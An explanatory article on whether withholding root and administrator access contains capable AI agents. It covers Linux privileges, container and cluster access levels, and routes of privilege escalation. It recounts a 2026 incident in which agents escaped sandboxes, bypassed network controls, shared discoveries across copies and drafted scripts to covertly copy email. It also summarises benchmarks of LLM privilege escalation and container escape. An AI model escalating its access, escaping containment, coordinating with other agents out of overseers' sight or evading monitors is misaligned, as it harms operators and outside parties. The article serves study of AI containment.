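# Whether withholding root and administrator access contains a capable AI agent

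## What root and administrator access are

Root is the account that can read, change and run anything on a Linux machine. Administrator access gives equivalent control over a service, a group of machines or a cloud account. Companies that run AI agents (language models connected to tools for executing commands) normally withhold both. They give the agent limited rights in a closed-off environment, and in principle it can do only what those rights permit. How far this still limits an agent that has become good at hacking depends largely on which rights are in question, since "the agent got admin" can describe several quite different situations.

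### How an operating system decides what a program may do

On Linux, every running program, or process, has a number that identifies the user it runs for. Every file has an owner and rules about who may read, write or execute it. A process can reach the disk, the network card or another process's memory only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which checks each request against the rules before acting on it. Root is user number 0. According to the Linux manual's *capabilities(7)*, processes with that number bypass all of the kernel's permission checks, while every other process goes through them in full.

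Root access was traditionally all-or-nothing, but since version 2.2, Linux has divided root's power into units that an operator can switch on and off separately. One unit lets a process ignore file permissions, another lets it reconfigure the network and the firewall, and another lets it load new code into the kernel. The Linux manual calls these units "capabilities", a word AI researchers use for something else. The division is meant to limit damage, because an intruder who takes over a program with one or two units gets less power than one who takes over a program with all of them. But so many operations depend on the unit for general system administration that the manual says it can plausibly be called "the new root".

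Security engineers call the rule behind all this least privilege: each program or user gets only the rights its task needs.

### Containers, virtual machines and clusters

An agent's code usually runs in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from the host machine and outside networks. The common kind that uses the fewest resources is a container, an isolated set of processes that shares the host's kernel. From inside, a container looks like a whole computer, with its own files, process list and root account.

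Root inside a container is not root on the host. The kernel can keep two sets of user numbers, so that a process is user 0 within the container and an unprivileged user outside it (see *user_namespaces(7)* in the Linux manual). The operator can also switch off most of the units of root's power before the container starts. If the operator has not set up separate numbering, user 0 in the container is also user 0 to the kernel. The isolation is then weaker, because only the missing units and the container's restricted view of the machine limit the process. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of escape, built at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, that assumes this difference between container root and host root. On most of the tasks the agent starts as root in its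 container, but it succeeds only if it reads a file on the host.

A virtual machine is a stronger kind of sandbox. It is a simulated computer with its own kernel, separated from the host by a program called a hypervisor. An intruder who exploits a flaw in that kernel gains control of only the virtual machine. Marchand and colleagues note that the largest providers typically rely on small virtual machines or on a substitute kernel placed between the container and the real one, while much of the open-source agent software, and the tooling on developers' own computers, relies on standard containers made with Docker, the most widely used container software. Operators also run containers inside virtual machines. In that case, "the host" means whatever lies directly beneath the container, and an agent with root on it may still be inside a virtual machine.

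The next level up from a single machine is a cluster, a group of machines that one piece of software, usually Kubernetes, manages as a unit. The level above that is a company's account with a cloud provider, through which it rents machines, storage and networks.

### Six levels of access

Most of the examples below date from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August.

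1. An ordinary user process may run programs, use the files its account owns and open whatever network connections the operator leaves available. An agent at this level can write and test a program in its own working folder. It cannot read another user's private files or change the firewall.
2. Root inside a container may do almost anything to the container's own contents, such as installing software or rewriting system files. One of OpenAI's agents obtained a root shell (a command line with root's rights) in a container that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal confirmed that its own platform and isolation held, so the agent had one customer's container and nothing beneath it.
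3. Root on the host machine reaches every container on that machine, including the files, the memory and any credentials inside. Agents got this far on at least one of Hugging Face's production machines.
4. A cluster administrator, in the words of Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization*, can "perform any action on any resource". That includes starting a new container on a machine in the cluster with the machine's own disk attached, which in practice amounts to root on the host. Agents did this in a research cluster belonging to OpenAI.
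5. A cloud-account administrator gives orders to the provider and not to any particular machine. The holder can rent a hundred new machines, connect them to the internet and leave the bill with the account's owner, all without logging in to a single machine that already exists. With credentials they had found, agents created new load balancers (which pass internet traffic on to internal machines) in OpenAI's cloud environment. This was a small use of the same sort of power.
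6. Whoever controls an organisation's identity and security systems decides who counts as an administrator anywhere in it, which credentials are valid and what the security team can see. The holder could make a new administrator for every system in the company and lock out the staff who would normally remove it. Agents held something like this in miniature when they obtained the signing key of one OpenAI service, because with the key they could issue themselves administrator credentials for that service.

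An agent often moves up these levels in order, but a file that a level 1 process can read may contain a credential for level 5. And even root on a host may be useless if nothing of value runs there.

Labels for access in public accounts can also be imprecise. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. OpenAI itself lists administrator rights over a Kubernetes cluster, tokens associated with its cloud services for secrets and for identity, and the new load balancers. That is clearly level 4 and some of level 5, but it doesn't show that the agents controlled the whole cloud account. OpenAI also describes one piece of access at Hugging Face as both "administrator-equivalent" and read-only, which presumably means that the agent could list everything in the cluster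 but couldn't change any of it with that credential.

### Four routes upward

Privilege escalation means gaining rights that nobody gave you. There are four ordinary ways to do it.

A software flaw is an error in the code that enforces a boundary, whether in the kernel, the container software or a service that handles logins. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, so no patch exists. Older flaws work just as well on a machine that nobody has updated. On 19 July, for example, agents gained root on one of OpenAI's machines through a kernel flaw that was already public. Marchand and colleagues cite surveys that list more than 200 weaknesses in the software and hardware that containers depend on.

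A misconfiguration is a setting that grants more access than its owner intended, even though nothing is broken. Typical cases are a container started in a mode that leaves it root's full powers, a host folder that the container can write to, and a control interface for the container software that a process inside the container can reach. In 2024 OpenAI reported that its model o1, during a hacking exercise, found an exposed control interface of this kind on the machine hosting the exercise and used it to read protected files.

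The third route is a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves to a system that its holder may act. A system that receives a valid credential generally cannot tell who is presenting it. In July one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, all for accounts with permission to write to the platform. Some credentials are within reach by design. The Kubernetes documentation warns that the built-in "edit" role, which cannot change anyone's permissions, can still read stored secrets and run containers under any service account (an identity for programs) in its part of the cluster. The role therefore carries the rights of all those accounts.

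Finally, a service or person with more rights can act on the agent's behalf. In many of their environments, OpenAI's agents had no internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, an internal software package server that did. The agents exploited a weakness to make Artifactory send requests for them (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). An agent can also persuade an engineer to approve a request, which gives it the use of the engineer's rights while the request runs. Marchand and colleagues excluded persuasion of operators and escapes through the hypervisor from their test, so a sandbox that passes it may still be vulnerable to both.

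Attackers can combine these routes. In June, agents started with the ordinary credential that OpenAI had issued to them for Artifactory and used a flaw in the server to turn it into an administrator credential. Attackers also use lateral movement, in which they use access to one system to reach others at the same level, until they find a machine that stores a credential with more privileges.

### Why agents get a shell and a network at all

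An agent with no access rights would be safe but useless. To fix a bug, it has to run the program, which requires a shell and usually means installing the libraries the program depends on. OpenAI says that before the incident it aimed to provide a usable computer environment with a shell, Python, a browser and package installation, and a network boundary that its engineers controlled separately from the container. Packages came through Artifactory so that containers would not have to contact public sites directly. Restrictions varied by task, and some tasks ran without internet access or without tools.

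Withholding access can also stop an agent from completing its task. On 8 May 2026, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet to complete that referred to files on Google Drive. The agent had no internet connection and could not get the files, so OpenAI had unintentionally given it an effectively impossible task. Operators who run thousands of varied tasks will keep meeting cases like this, and the easy remedy each time is to give the agent a little more access.

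A human intruder normally has to find a way to run code on the target's machines, and much of ordinary security work goes into preventing that. An agent can already do so. Marchand and colleagues point out that the operator grants code execution by design, so initial access is no barrier and the only question left is whether the agent can get out of its sandbox. In OpenAI's case, many research containers also shared a single Artifactory credential, so their agents started partway along the third route as well.

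### What "contained" can mean

People who call an agent contained may mean that it stays on its machine, that it does not affect outside systems, or that it does not gain lasting control of computing power. Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true.

On 9 July an OpenAI agent obtained root on the virtual machine beneath its container and then tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's outbound network controls stopped it at first, so although it had left its container, it touched nothing outside the company until it got around those controls through Artifactory. In May, agents in separate containers had already begun to affect a shared system, and through it each other, without escaping. They left notes for one another on the Artifactory server using the credential they already had, and OpenAI says that building this message board required no vulnerability.

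Root on the host is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to gain lasting control of computing power. The concern is a rogue deployment, in which copies of a model run on real infrastructure without their owner's permission or oversight. One form of particular concern is autonomous replication, where an agent obtains computing power, copies itself onto it and keeps the copy running without human help. An agent could break out of its container, damage a dozen outside systems and still stop when its operator ends the run. But an agent with a working cloud credential and a network connection might rent machines for itself from inside an intact container.

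### Capability and propensity

Risk depends on both a model's capability, which is what it can do when someone tells it to try, and its propensity, which is what it does when nobody has told it to. Of the two main kinds of evidence about agents and access, one mostly measures capability and the other mostly measures propensity.

Controlled tests measure what a model can do. Marchand and colleagues told their agents that the objective was to escape, built a known weakness into every task and ran no intrusion detection. Those choices are sensible for that purpose, but the results don't show how often a model would try to escape without being told to.

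Incidents are evidence of what AI agents tend to do. OpenAI describes dangerous actions "that no human directed" and suggests that one of its training runs had reinforced probing of the surrounding infrastructure, which may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques later. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved and reasoned. Incidents also show some of what agents can do, but not the limits of their abilities. Estimating how often such incidents occur requires counting the runs in which nothing happened as well.

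The July incident is slightly unclear evidence of propensity, because OpenAI had asked those agents to exploit software, though not Hugging Face's, and had run them without the safeguards its public products have. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI had trained for persistence. The agent with the spreadsheet in May is in some ways better evidence. It had an office task and no instruction to attack anything, but when it could not reach the files, it tried to make Artifactory fetch outside material for it. The attempt failed, so it is weak evidence of capability.

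## Arguments for and against relying on restricted access

The case for withholding root long predates AI agents. In the 1970s, many people ran their own programs on one shared computer, and the operator could not vouch for the people or the programs. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles for such machines, including least privilege. Most later arguments for restricting an AI agent's access build on that principle or take it for granted.

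### Least privilege as an argument

Saltzer and Schroeder made fairly modest claims for the principle of least privilege. They wrote that it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". It also leaves fewer privileged programs that can interfere with one another, so an investigator who suspects misuse has less to check, and it gives designers a basis for deciding where to put internal walls. They did not expect it to keep out every determined intruder. They reported that testers had tried to break into many general-purpose systems, and that in every case users could write programs that reached information they had no right to see. "No one knows how to build a system without flaws", they wrote, and they offered their design principles as a way to make the flaws fewer and less serious.

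Their list also includes separation of privilege, which means requiring two keys held by different people or programs, as banks do for safe-deposit boxes, so that a single accident, deception or breach of trust is not enough to gain access. Another principle, least common mechanism, means sharing as few parts as possible between users, because every shared part is a possible path from one user to another. Artifactory, the package server on which OpenAI's agents left each other notes, was one such shared part.

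The main attraction of least privilege for AI agents is that it works the same way whatever the agent is trying to do. The kernel applies the same check to an agent that misreads its instructions, one that an outsider has tricked, and one with some goal of its own, so the operator doesn't need to know which it is dealing with.

### Separating power from capability

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took this idea much further in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They treat AI as a general-purpose technology on the scale of electricity, reject "fast takeoff" scenarios, and expect people to stay in control of it. The technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarizes them as predicting that a growing share of human jobs will consist of working with AI and controlling it.

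Narayanan and Kapoor replace "intelligence" with two concepts, capability and power. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment", in a passage quoted in AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). A model can be an excellent hacker and still have little power if it has no network connection, credentials or money. A diagram in their essay contrasts two accounts of how people might lose control of AI. In one, according to dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, more capable models inevitably become more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor don't take the step from capability to power as given, and they focus most of their safety effort on it, through institutions, incentives and regulation.

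They also use least privilege to argue against the main alternative, alignment, which means training a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. A model can judge whether a request is harmful only if it knows a good deal about the user and the context, which requires access to personal information. That access breaks the rule of least privilege and creates a new way for data to leak. They prefer to audit a system before and during its use, and to monitor it and bring in a person when its behaviour departs from what the operator expected.

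In September 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor restated the thesis of their paper "AI as Normal Technology" in their newsletter of the same name. They wrote that many limits on an AI system's power "are (and should be) external to those systems", so a model can't remove them by improving its own design.

Withholding root may not be a limit of this kind. If a bank requires a human officer's signature on a transfer, the requirement stays in place however good the model becomes at programming. A file permission is also external to the model, but software enforces it, and a hacking agent's skill consists largely of finding errors in software. In this area, a more capable agent can gain power that nobody granted it. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right in general about banks, courts and hospitals and still overestimate how well the Linux kernel can restrict such an agent.

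### The confinement debate

An older literature asks whether people could keep a machine more intelligent than themselves in a "box", a computer with almost no contact with the outside world. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge thought confinement "intrinsically impractical" in the long run, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that intelligence is "inherently impossible to control". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, tested the human side of the problem with a role-play in which one person plays the confined AI and tries to persuade another to release it. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) review these positions and treat the role-play and a replication of it as informal evidence that human factors make containment hard. But this evidence concerns persuasion and has little bearing on how hard it is to gain root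 on a well-run machine.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed tripwires, monitors that shut a system down when it seems to be behaving dangerously. Babcock and colleagues argue that a tripwire would be ineffective against an AI with full control of its hardware, but that a security boundary inside the machine could keep the tripwire out of the AI's reach. This is a better reason to withhold root than most that defenders of the restriction give. Even if the restriction does little to stop the agent directly, it protects the monitors that might stop it. Saltzer and Schroeder made a similar point in 1975 when they wrote that protection mechanisms may also have to protect themselves.

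Babcock and colleagues make the pessimistic assumption that the "basic AI drives" thesis is true, meaning that an advanced AI with almost any goal will tend to develop the subgoals of preserving itself, improving itself and acquiring resources. Even if the thesis is false, they say, it may still serve as an upper bound on the difficulty of containment. They agree with the sceptics that containment is not a long-term solution. They want it so that researchers can test systems that are meant to have other, more robust safety properties before anyone knows whether they do.

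They also found that every major virtualisation and sandboxing product they checked had had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years, and that new flaws kept appearing at a rate that suggested many more. They thought engineers could probably find and fix all the flaws that are easy enough for a human to find, but saw no reason to believe that the products would then contain something smarter than a human. Disconnecting the machine from the internet would not be enough either, because an AI could still tamper with the tests, the monitoring and the hardware.

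Babcock and colleagues also considered cost. "Light" containment uses cheap and convenient tools such as virtual machines, firewalls and software sandboxes. "Medium" containment costs more, but within the same order of magnitude, and might add specialised hardware or outside supervision that the operator tests in regular drills. "Heavy" containment is for a superintelligence and might mean limiting the system's output to a few yes-or-no answers, or running all of its computations in encrypted form. They expected competition to rule out heavy containment, since any laboratory that used it would fall behind. On this scale, the containers, small virtual machines and network controls around today's agents are mostly light containment, which they thought unlikely to hold a superintelligence but useful against weaker systems.

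They also foresaw a difficulty particular to AI work. Large models run on clusters of machines with graphics processors, and none of the sandboxing tools they examined was designed for such clusters. Programs that use graphics processors tend to need greater privileges than ordinary ones because the drivers require low-level access to the hardware, and the drivers are complicated enough to offer many places to attack. An AI workload may therefore need more access than least privilege would suggest for a program that appears so simple. They proposed combining several dissimilar barriers with intrusion detection, so that a flaw in one barrier does not defeat the others.

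### Harm that needs no root

Even if the barriers hold, an agent can still do damage with the access it has. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that the biggest complication in a general-purpose system is that the "intruder" may be a legitimate user. They used "confinement" to mean letting a borrowed program see some data while ensuring that it cannot release the data, which is a narrower problem than the one the term describes in the later AI literature. An agent that reads a company's email to draft replies is a borrowed program in this sense, and it can leak the email from an ordinary user process.

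Experience with real agents supports the point. In *AI does not know what it doesn’t know*, the economist V. Anantha Nageswaran describes a paper called *Agents of Chaos*, in which 20 researchers spent two weeks attacking agents that had working email accounts, persistent memory, a shell and authority to act for their owners. The researchers documented 11 successful attacks. Agents disclosed private medical records, wiped email servers and sent defamatory messages, and a forged governance document gave one attacker control that persisted across sessions. The researchers were looking for failures, so the 11 cases don't show how often agents fail, and the harm began with people who deceived the agents. But the agents' owners had already given them the email and the shell. In a case at OpenAI that involved no outside attacker, an agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email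 to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026).

Spreading needs no root either: in METR's rogue replication threat model, the agents' main need is computing power, which they could rent.

This objection applies more strongly to withholding root than to least privilege as a whole. An operator who follows least privilege strictly would let the email agent read one mailbox and save drafts, but would leave sending to a person. That removes much of the risk but also makes the agent less useful.

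### Replies in 2025 and 2026

In its 2025 response to Narayanan and Kapoor, AI Futures Project called control an important part of a safety plan in the early stages, while AI is close to human level, because it buys time to find something better. In its own scenario, a "mediocre control system" is one of the things that allow humanity to survive. It grants that such measures might work indefinitely if AI stayed limited and unagentic. But it doubts that AI will stay that way, because it expects a loop of AI improving AI to begin within two to ten years.

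One argument against relying on restricted access starts from a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all security problems into those where the adversary is Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, and those where it isn't. Good passwords are enough against ordinary criminals but useless against Mossad. Ordinary security assumes that you know who at least some of your friends are, that your enemies spend less than a state would, and that hackers cannot overturn the legal order. A hostile superintelligence would break all three assumptions. Intelligence agencies also worry about whether their own staff are loyal, which corresponds to alignment in the analogy.

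The analogy is persuasive for the most capable agents, but it doesn't help determine how capable a particular agent is. The two camps disagree less about systems near human level than the titles of their essays suggest. Much of their disagreement is about how long AI systems will stay near that level.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needed no scientific breakthroughs. A forum reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, called the idea that controlling AI requires no technical breakthrough "deeply wrong". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) discusses a different doubt, raised by the journalist Derek Thompson. He accepts that AI has so far affected jobs slowly but argues that its emergent capabilities make it fundamentally different from earlier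 technologies. This worry applies directly to permissions, because an operator sets them for the skills the agent is known to have. If the next version is good at finding kernel flaws, permissions that were strict last month may be too loose today.

Narayanan and Kapoor shifted their position somewhat after the incidents of mid-2026. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in their newsletter in September 2026, they write that people in AI safety mostly saw a crisis of alignment, while security practitioners mostly saw companies that had neglected basic precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the practitioners about what went wrong, arguing that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Though they remain "cautiously optimistic", they now write that securing AI agents is "not a solved problem", and that controlling more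 capable agents will require enough investment in developing better methods, turning research into usable tools, and getting organisations to adopt them.

The claim about prevention is plausible, since the mistakes included ones as ordinary as sharing one Artifactory credential among many containers. But it covers only one set of agents and one set of mistakes, which is presumably why it comes with the condition about investment.

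Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was not reassured. In a speech reported by Hindustan Times, he asked, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" Russell assumes that greater capability brings greater power, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. As evidence, he said escaped agents had taken control of "a large part of OpenAI", a stronger claim than OpenAI's own report supports.

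### The arithmetic of attempts and barriers

Much of this disagreement depends on what happens when agents can try repeatedly. Suppose each attempt to get past a barrier has a 1% chance of success, regardless of whether earlier attempts failed. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 99.9% for 700 attempts. Making 700 attempts is realistic, since about 700 agents cooperated in the July attack on Hugging Face, according to The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (2026), and one agent can make many attempts.

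More barriers help a great deal if they too are independent. If an attempt has a 10% chance of passing each of three barriers, its chance of passing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The chance that at least one of 700 attempts succeeds is then about 50%. A fourth such barrier would reduce it to about 7%.

But a software flaw is either there or not. If a machine has no flaw that the agent is able to use, attempt number 700 fails just as attempt number 1 did. Let *q* be the chance that a usable hole exists, and *r* the chance that a single attempt finds it if it does. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then

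*q*(1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ)

As *n* grows, the part in brackets approaches 1 and the whole approaches *q*. It never exceeds *q*, however many attempts the agents make.

Saltzer and Schroeder's "work factor" shows the practical side of this distinction. It compares the effort needed to get round a mechanism with the attacker's resources. A four-letter password has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities, so a patient attacker can always find it, and a computer that tries a million a second needs less than half a second. Many other mechanisms have no list of possibilities to try, so the attacker has to look for an error in the implementation. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that it is very hard to estimate reliably how long that search will take. In the notation above, *r* is unknown, and *q* usually is too.

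The difference is easy to miss because very different systems can look the same on a first attempt. In each row of this table, a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time.

| Chance a usable hole exists (*q*) | Chance one attempt finds it (*r*) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 700 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
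| 1% | 100% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A tester has to attempt each system more than once to tell the rows apart. Researchers often report pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in *k* attempts. If pass@k keeps climbing towards 100%, the systems resemble the top row. If it levels off, the remaining systems probably have no hole that this particular model can use.

The positions in the debate correspond roughly to different estimates of *q*. Security practitioners who blame OpenAI's precautions are in effect saying that the company's own choices made *q* high and that ordinary work would have lowered it. Babcock and colleagues, who doubt sandboxes, in effect put *q* close to 100% for a superintelligence. Both can be right, because *q* depends on the attacker as well as on the machine. A flaw that no current model can exploit does not raise *q* today, but it may next year if a more capable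 model can exploit it.

The ceiling also applies only to a system that stays the same. Operators install updates, change settings and add tools, and each change can open a new hole. If a configuration has a 10% chance of containing a usable hole, and an operator goes through 20 independent configurations in a year, the chance that at least one has a usable hole is 88%, by the same formula as for independent attempts.

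Sharing discoveries makes a large difference when agents face several barriers in a row. With the same three barriers, each passed 10% of the time, the chance that any of 100 attempts gets through all three is 9.5% if every attempt has to start from the beginning. If agents share what they find, every attempt can start behind the last barrier that any of them has passed. Even if each attempt tackles only one barrier, the agents then get through all three within 100 attempts 99.8% of the time. They need 30 attempts on average, compared with 1,000 for isolated agents. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents divided up the work and shared discoveries. Sharing cannot create a hole where none exists, so it does not raise the ceiling. Copies of one model also probably overlook many of the same things, which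 makes 700 of them less effective than 700 independent attackers.

The barriers may not be independent. If one stolen credential opens all three, each attempt has a 10% chance of success instead of 0.1%, and at least one of 700 attempts is almost certain to succeed. The ceiling rises in the same way. If each barrier has a 10% chance of having a hole, the chance that all three do is 0.1% when the holes arise separately, but 10% when a single mistake causes all of them. Nageswaran draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and argued that complex, tightly coupled systems fail through interactions between their parts, even when each part works as designed. Babcock and colleagues advise combining different kinds of barrier, and Saltzer and Schroeder advise sharing as little as possible. Both practices make independence more likely.

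All of these figures assume that agents are allowed to keep trying. Suppose an attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and the operator notices 5% of failed attempts and stops every agent the first time it notices one. The chance that the agents ever succeed is then about 17%, even with no limit on the number of attempts. If the operator notices half of the failures, the chance falls to about 2%. Babcock and colleagues want intrusion detection because it penalizes failed attempts and keeps an AI from accumulating progress over time. They also expected that developers who get too many false alarms might start to ignore the tripwires or switch them off.

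## Tests of gaining root and leaving a container

A tester can set *q* to 100% in the formula *q*(1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ) by building a machine with a known hole that the agent is skilled enough to use. The share of runs in which the agent succeeds is then an estimate of *r*. Most controlled tests of AI agents and access rights work this way. They are good evidence of how well agents find and use weaknesses, but almost no evidence of how many real machines have them.

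### Gaining root on one machine

In the simplest tests, an agent starts as an ordinary user on a Linux machine and tries to become root. For *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), Happe, Kaplan and Cito built 12 virtual machines, each secure apart from one planted weakness. A small program logged in, then repeatedly asked a language model for the next command, ran it and returned the output. It stopped when the model reached root or had used up 60 steps.

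Six of the weaknesses were passwords or keys that were easy to guess or were stored where the user could read them. The other six were overly broad permissions or badly configured scheduled jobs. None of the 12 required a kernel flaw. These weaknesses are similar to the ones used by professional penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems. In earlier interviews, testers told Happe and Cito that they never have time to look for zero-days on such jobs and rely on known weaknesses and insecure settings.

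GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the strongest models, reached root on 33% of the machines unaided. It reached 66% when it kept a running summary of what it had learned, and 83% when the researchers added a hint about where to look. GPT-3.5-Turbo reached root on 16–50% of the machines, depending on the set-up, and Meta's Llama 3 models on 0–33%. Of two older automated tools, one solved two machines and the other solved one. A human tester with seven years' experience solved nine (75%), but this was one person with about five minutes per machine, so it is a low estimate of what a human can do.

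Those scores are now out of date. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 ten times on each of the same 12 scenarios, and it reached root in all 120 runs. Their main result concerns a far smaller model, with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which fits on a single consumer graphics card. Before special training, it reached root within 20 rounds in 40.8% of runs, where a round is one call to the model plus the commands it issues. Training it to imitate a larger model's successful attempts raised this to 79.2%, and then letting it practise with a reward for reaching root raised it to 93.3%.

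Training the small model cost an estimated $121. After that, each success cost about 0.2 cents, compared with 18 cents for Claude Opus 4.7. The small model also succeeded more often within five rounds, at 78.3% compared with 66.7% for Claude.

To guard against memorised answers, Normann and colleagues trained the small model on program-generated machines that contained none of the test's passwords, file locations or exploitable programs. Ten of the 12 test scenarios belonged to families of weakness that the model had practised on. The researchers excluded from training the family that involves a user who may control the container software. In that scenario, the model reached root within 20 rounds in only two of ten runs, and the other eight runs were its only failures in the whole test. It identified the weakness each time but couldn't use it to gain root on the target. Gemma 4 31B, a larger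 model without the special training, solved the scenario in all ten runs. The special training seems to prepare a small model much better for new examples of familiar weaknesses than for unfamiliar ones.

Better prompting helps small models too. In *Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents*, Probst, Happe and Cito (2026) raised the success rates of two small models from 8% to 67% without retraining, using hints and techniques such as having the model reflect on its progress. The models' main difficulty was finding the weakness, and once they had found it, they could usually exploit it.

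Results like these are easy to interpret when the machine has exactly one planted flaw. If the agent gets root, it almost certainly found and used that flaw, and if it fails, it has failed at that kind of weakness. But real servers may be harder or easier to attack. A well-run server may have no such flaw, in which case even Claude Opus 4.7 would fail with these methods, and a neglected one may have several. The tests also differ in how much access the agent gained. In the 2023 test it ended with root on a virtual machine, whereas in the later one the target was itself a container, so in most scenarios the agent went only from level 1 to level 2. An operator who leaves a working password in a readable file should still assume that an agent, even a small one, will find it.

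### A container inside a virtual machine

SandboxEscapeBench, a test that Marchand and colleagues built at Oxford and the AI Security Institute (AISI), starts where most of those runs ended, with the agent in control of its container. The agent then has to get out.

Testing container escape safely requires a second barrier outside the container. For each run, the researchers created a virtual machine, put a secret string in a file on its disk, started a container inside it and gave the agent a command line in the container. The agent succeeded if it submitted the secret. An agent that escaped the container was then on the virtual machine, which the hypervisor still separated from the real computer. Success usually means going from access level 2 to level 3, or at least reading files that normally require level 3.

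The 18 tasks cover three layers of software. Four concern orchestration (managing containers across machines, as Kubernetes does), eight concern the runtime (the software that starts and runs each container), and six concern the kernel. A security expert graded the tasks' difficulty from 1 to 5. Two others graded them independently, and their grades never differed from the first expert's by more than two. The time estimates assume someone who already knows container escapes and can look things up.

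| Grade | Tasks | Estimated time for a specialist | What the task takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | under 10 minutes | spotting an obvious misconfiguration |
| 2 | 3 | 10–30 minutes | a well-known technique |
| 3 | 7 | 30 minutes–2 hours | knowledge of a specific flaw, or several steps |
| 4 | 2 | 30 minutes–1 hour | research into a complex documented flaw |
| 5 | 3 | 1–2 hours | a kernel exploit or a sophisticated runtime flaw |

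Nine models made five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. The agents had a command line, a way to submit the secret and an internet connection, but no search tool. The prompt told them that they were assisting an ethical security company and could do anything necessary. If an agent stopped to talk, an automatic message told it to proceed.

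### Half overall, and none of the hardest tasks

GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Among smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 escaped in 18% and GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, in 16%.

The two leaders' success rates dropped steeply at the higher grades, to 40% at grade 3 and zero at grades 4 and 5. Opus 4.5's overall rate of 49% is 44 of 90 runs, and its 40% at grade 3 is 14 of 35. That leaves 30 successes for the 30 runs at grades 1 and 2, so it seems to have escaped every time the container was badly configured. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* notes that such misconfigurations easily arise in developers' tools and in hastily assembled tests of agents. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) examined AI hacking tools and found some whose settings defeated the container's isolation, and three with no operating-system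 sandbox.

A run costs about $1, so an agent or attacker can also afford to try many times. That makes the lack of successes at grades 4 and 5, in 25 runs per model, less reassuring. If the true chance of success were the same on all five of these tasks, 25 straight failures would be compatible with a chance as high as 11%. Even if the chance were 1%, a hundred independent attempts would more likely than not include at least one success, and they would cost about $100.

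Larger token budgets also helped, with each doubling adding about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. This is an average over very different weaknesses, and individual tasks did not all follow it. On one task, almost all the successful runs used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that an agent cut off earlier had little chance. On another, both short and long runs succeeded, so many short attempts might work better than one long one. Most successful runs took fewer than 25 messages, which leaves a human supervisor little time to notice and step in.

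To separate finding a weakness from using it, Marchand and colleagues gave GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 a hint that named the weakness. With fewer than 100,000 tokens, the hint made both models much faster, which fits what Probst and colleagues found with small models. With larger budgets, the hint still roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but barely changed GPT-5's. The researchers guess that GPT-5 learned useful things about its surroundings by exploring without a hint, and that the hint narrowed its search too early. For an operator, the results with hints are probably the safer guide to what an agent could do after learning of a weakness from another agent or a public security notice.

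Some of the low scores partly reflect how willing the model was to attempt an escape. GPT-5.2, a newer model than GPT-5, escaped in only 27% of its runs. The researchers suggest that a training update may have reduced its skill at long tasks. But the model also stopped before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed runs, and in nearly half of all its runs it wrote something resembling a refusal, often asking for explicit authorisation first. Its score is therefore a lower bound on what it could do and doesn't measure how strong the container was.

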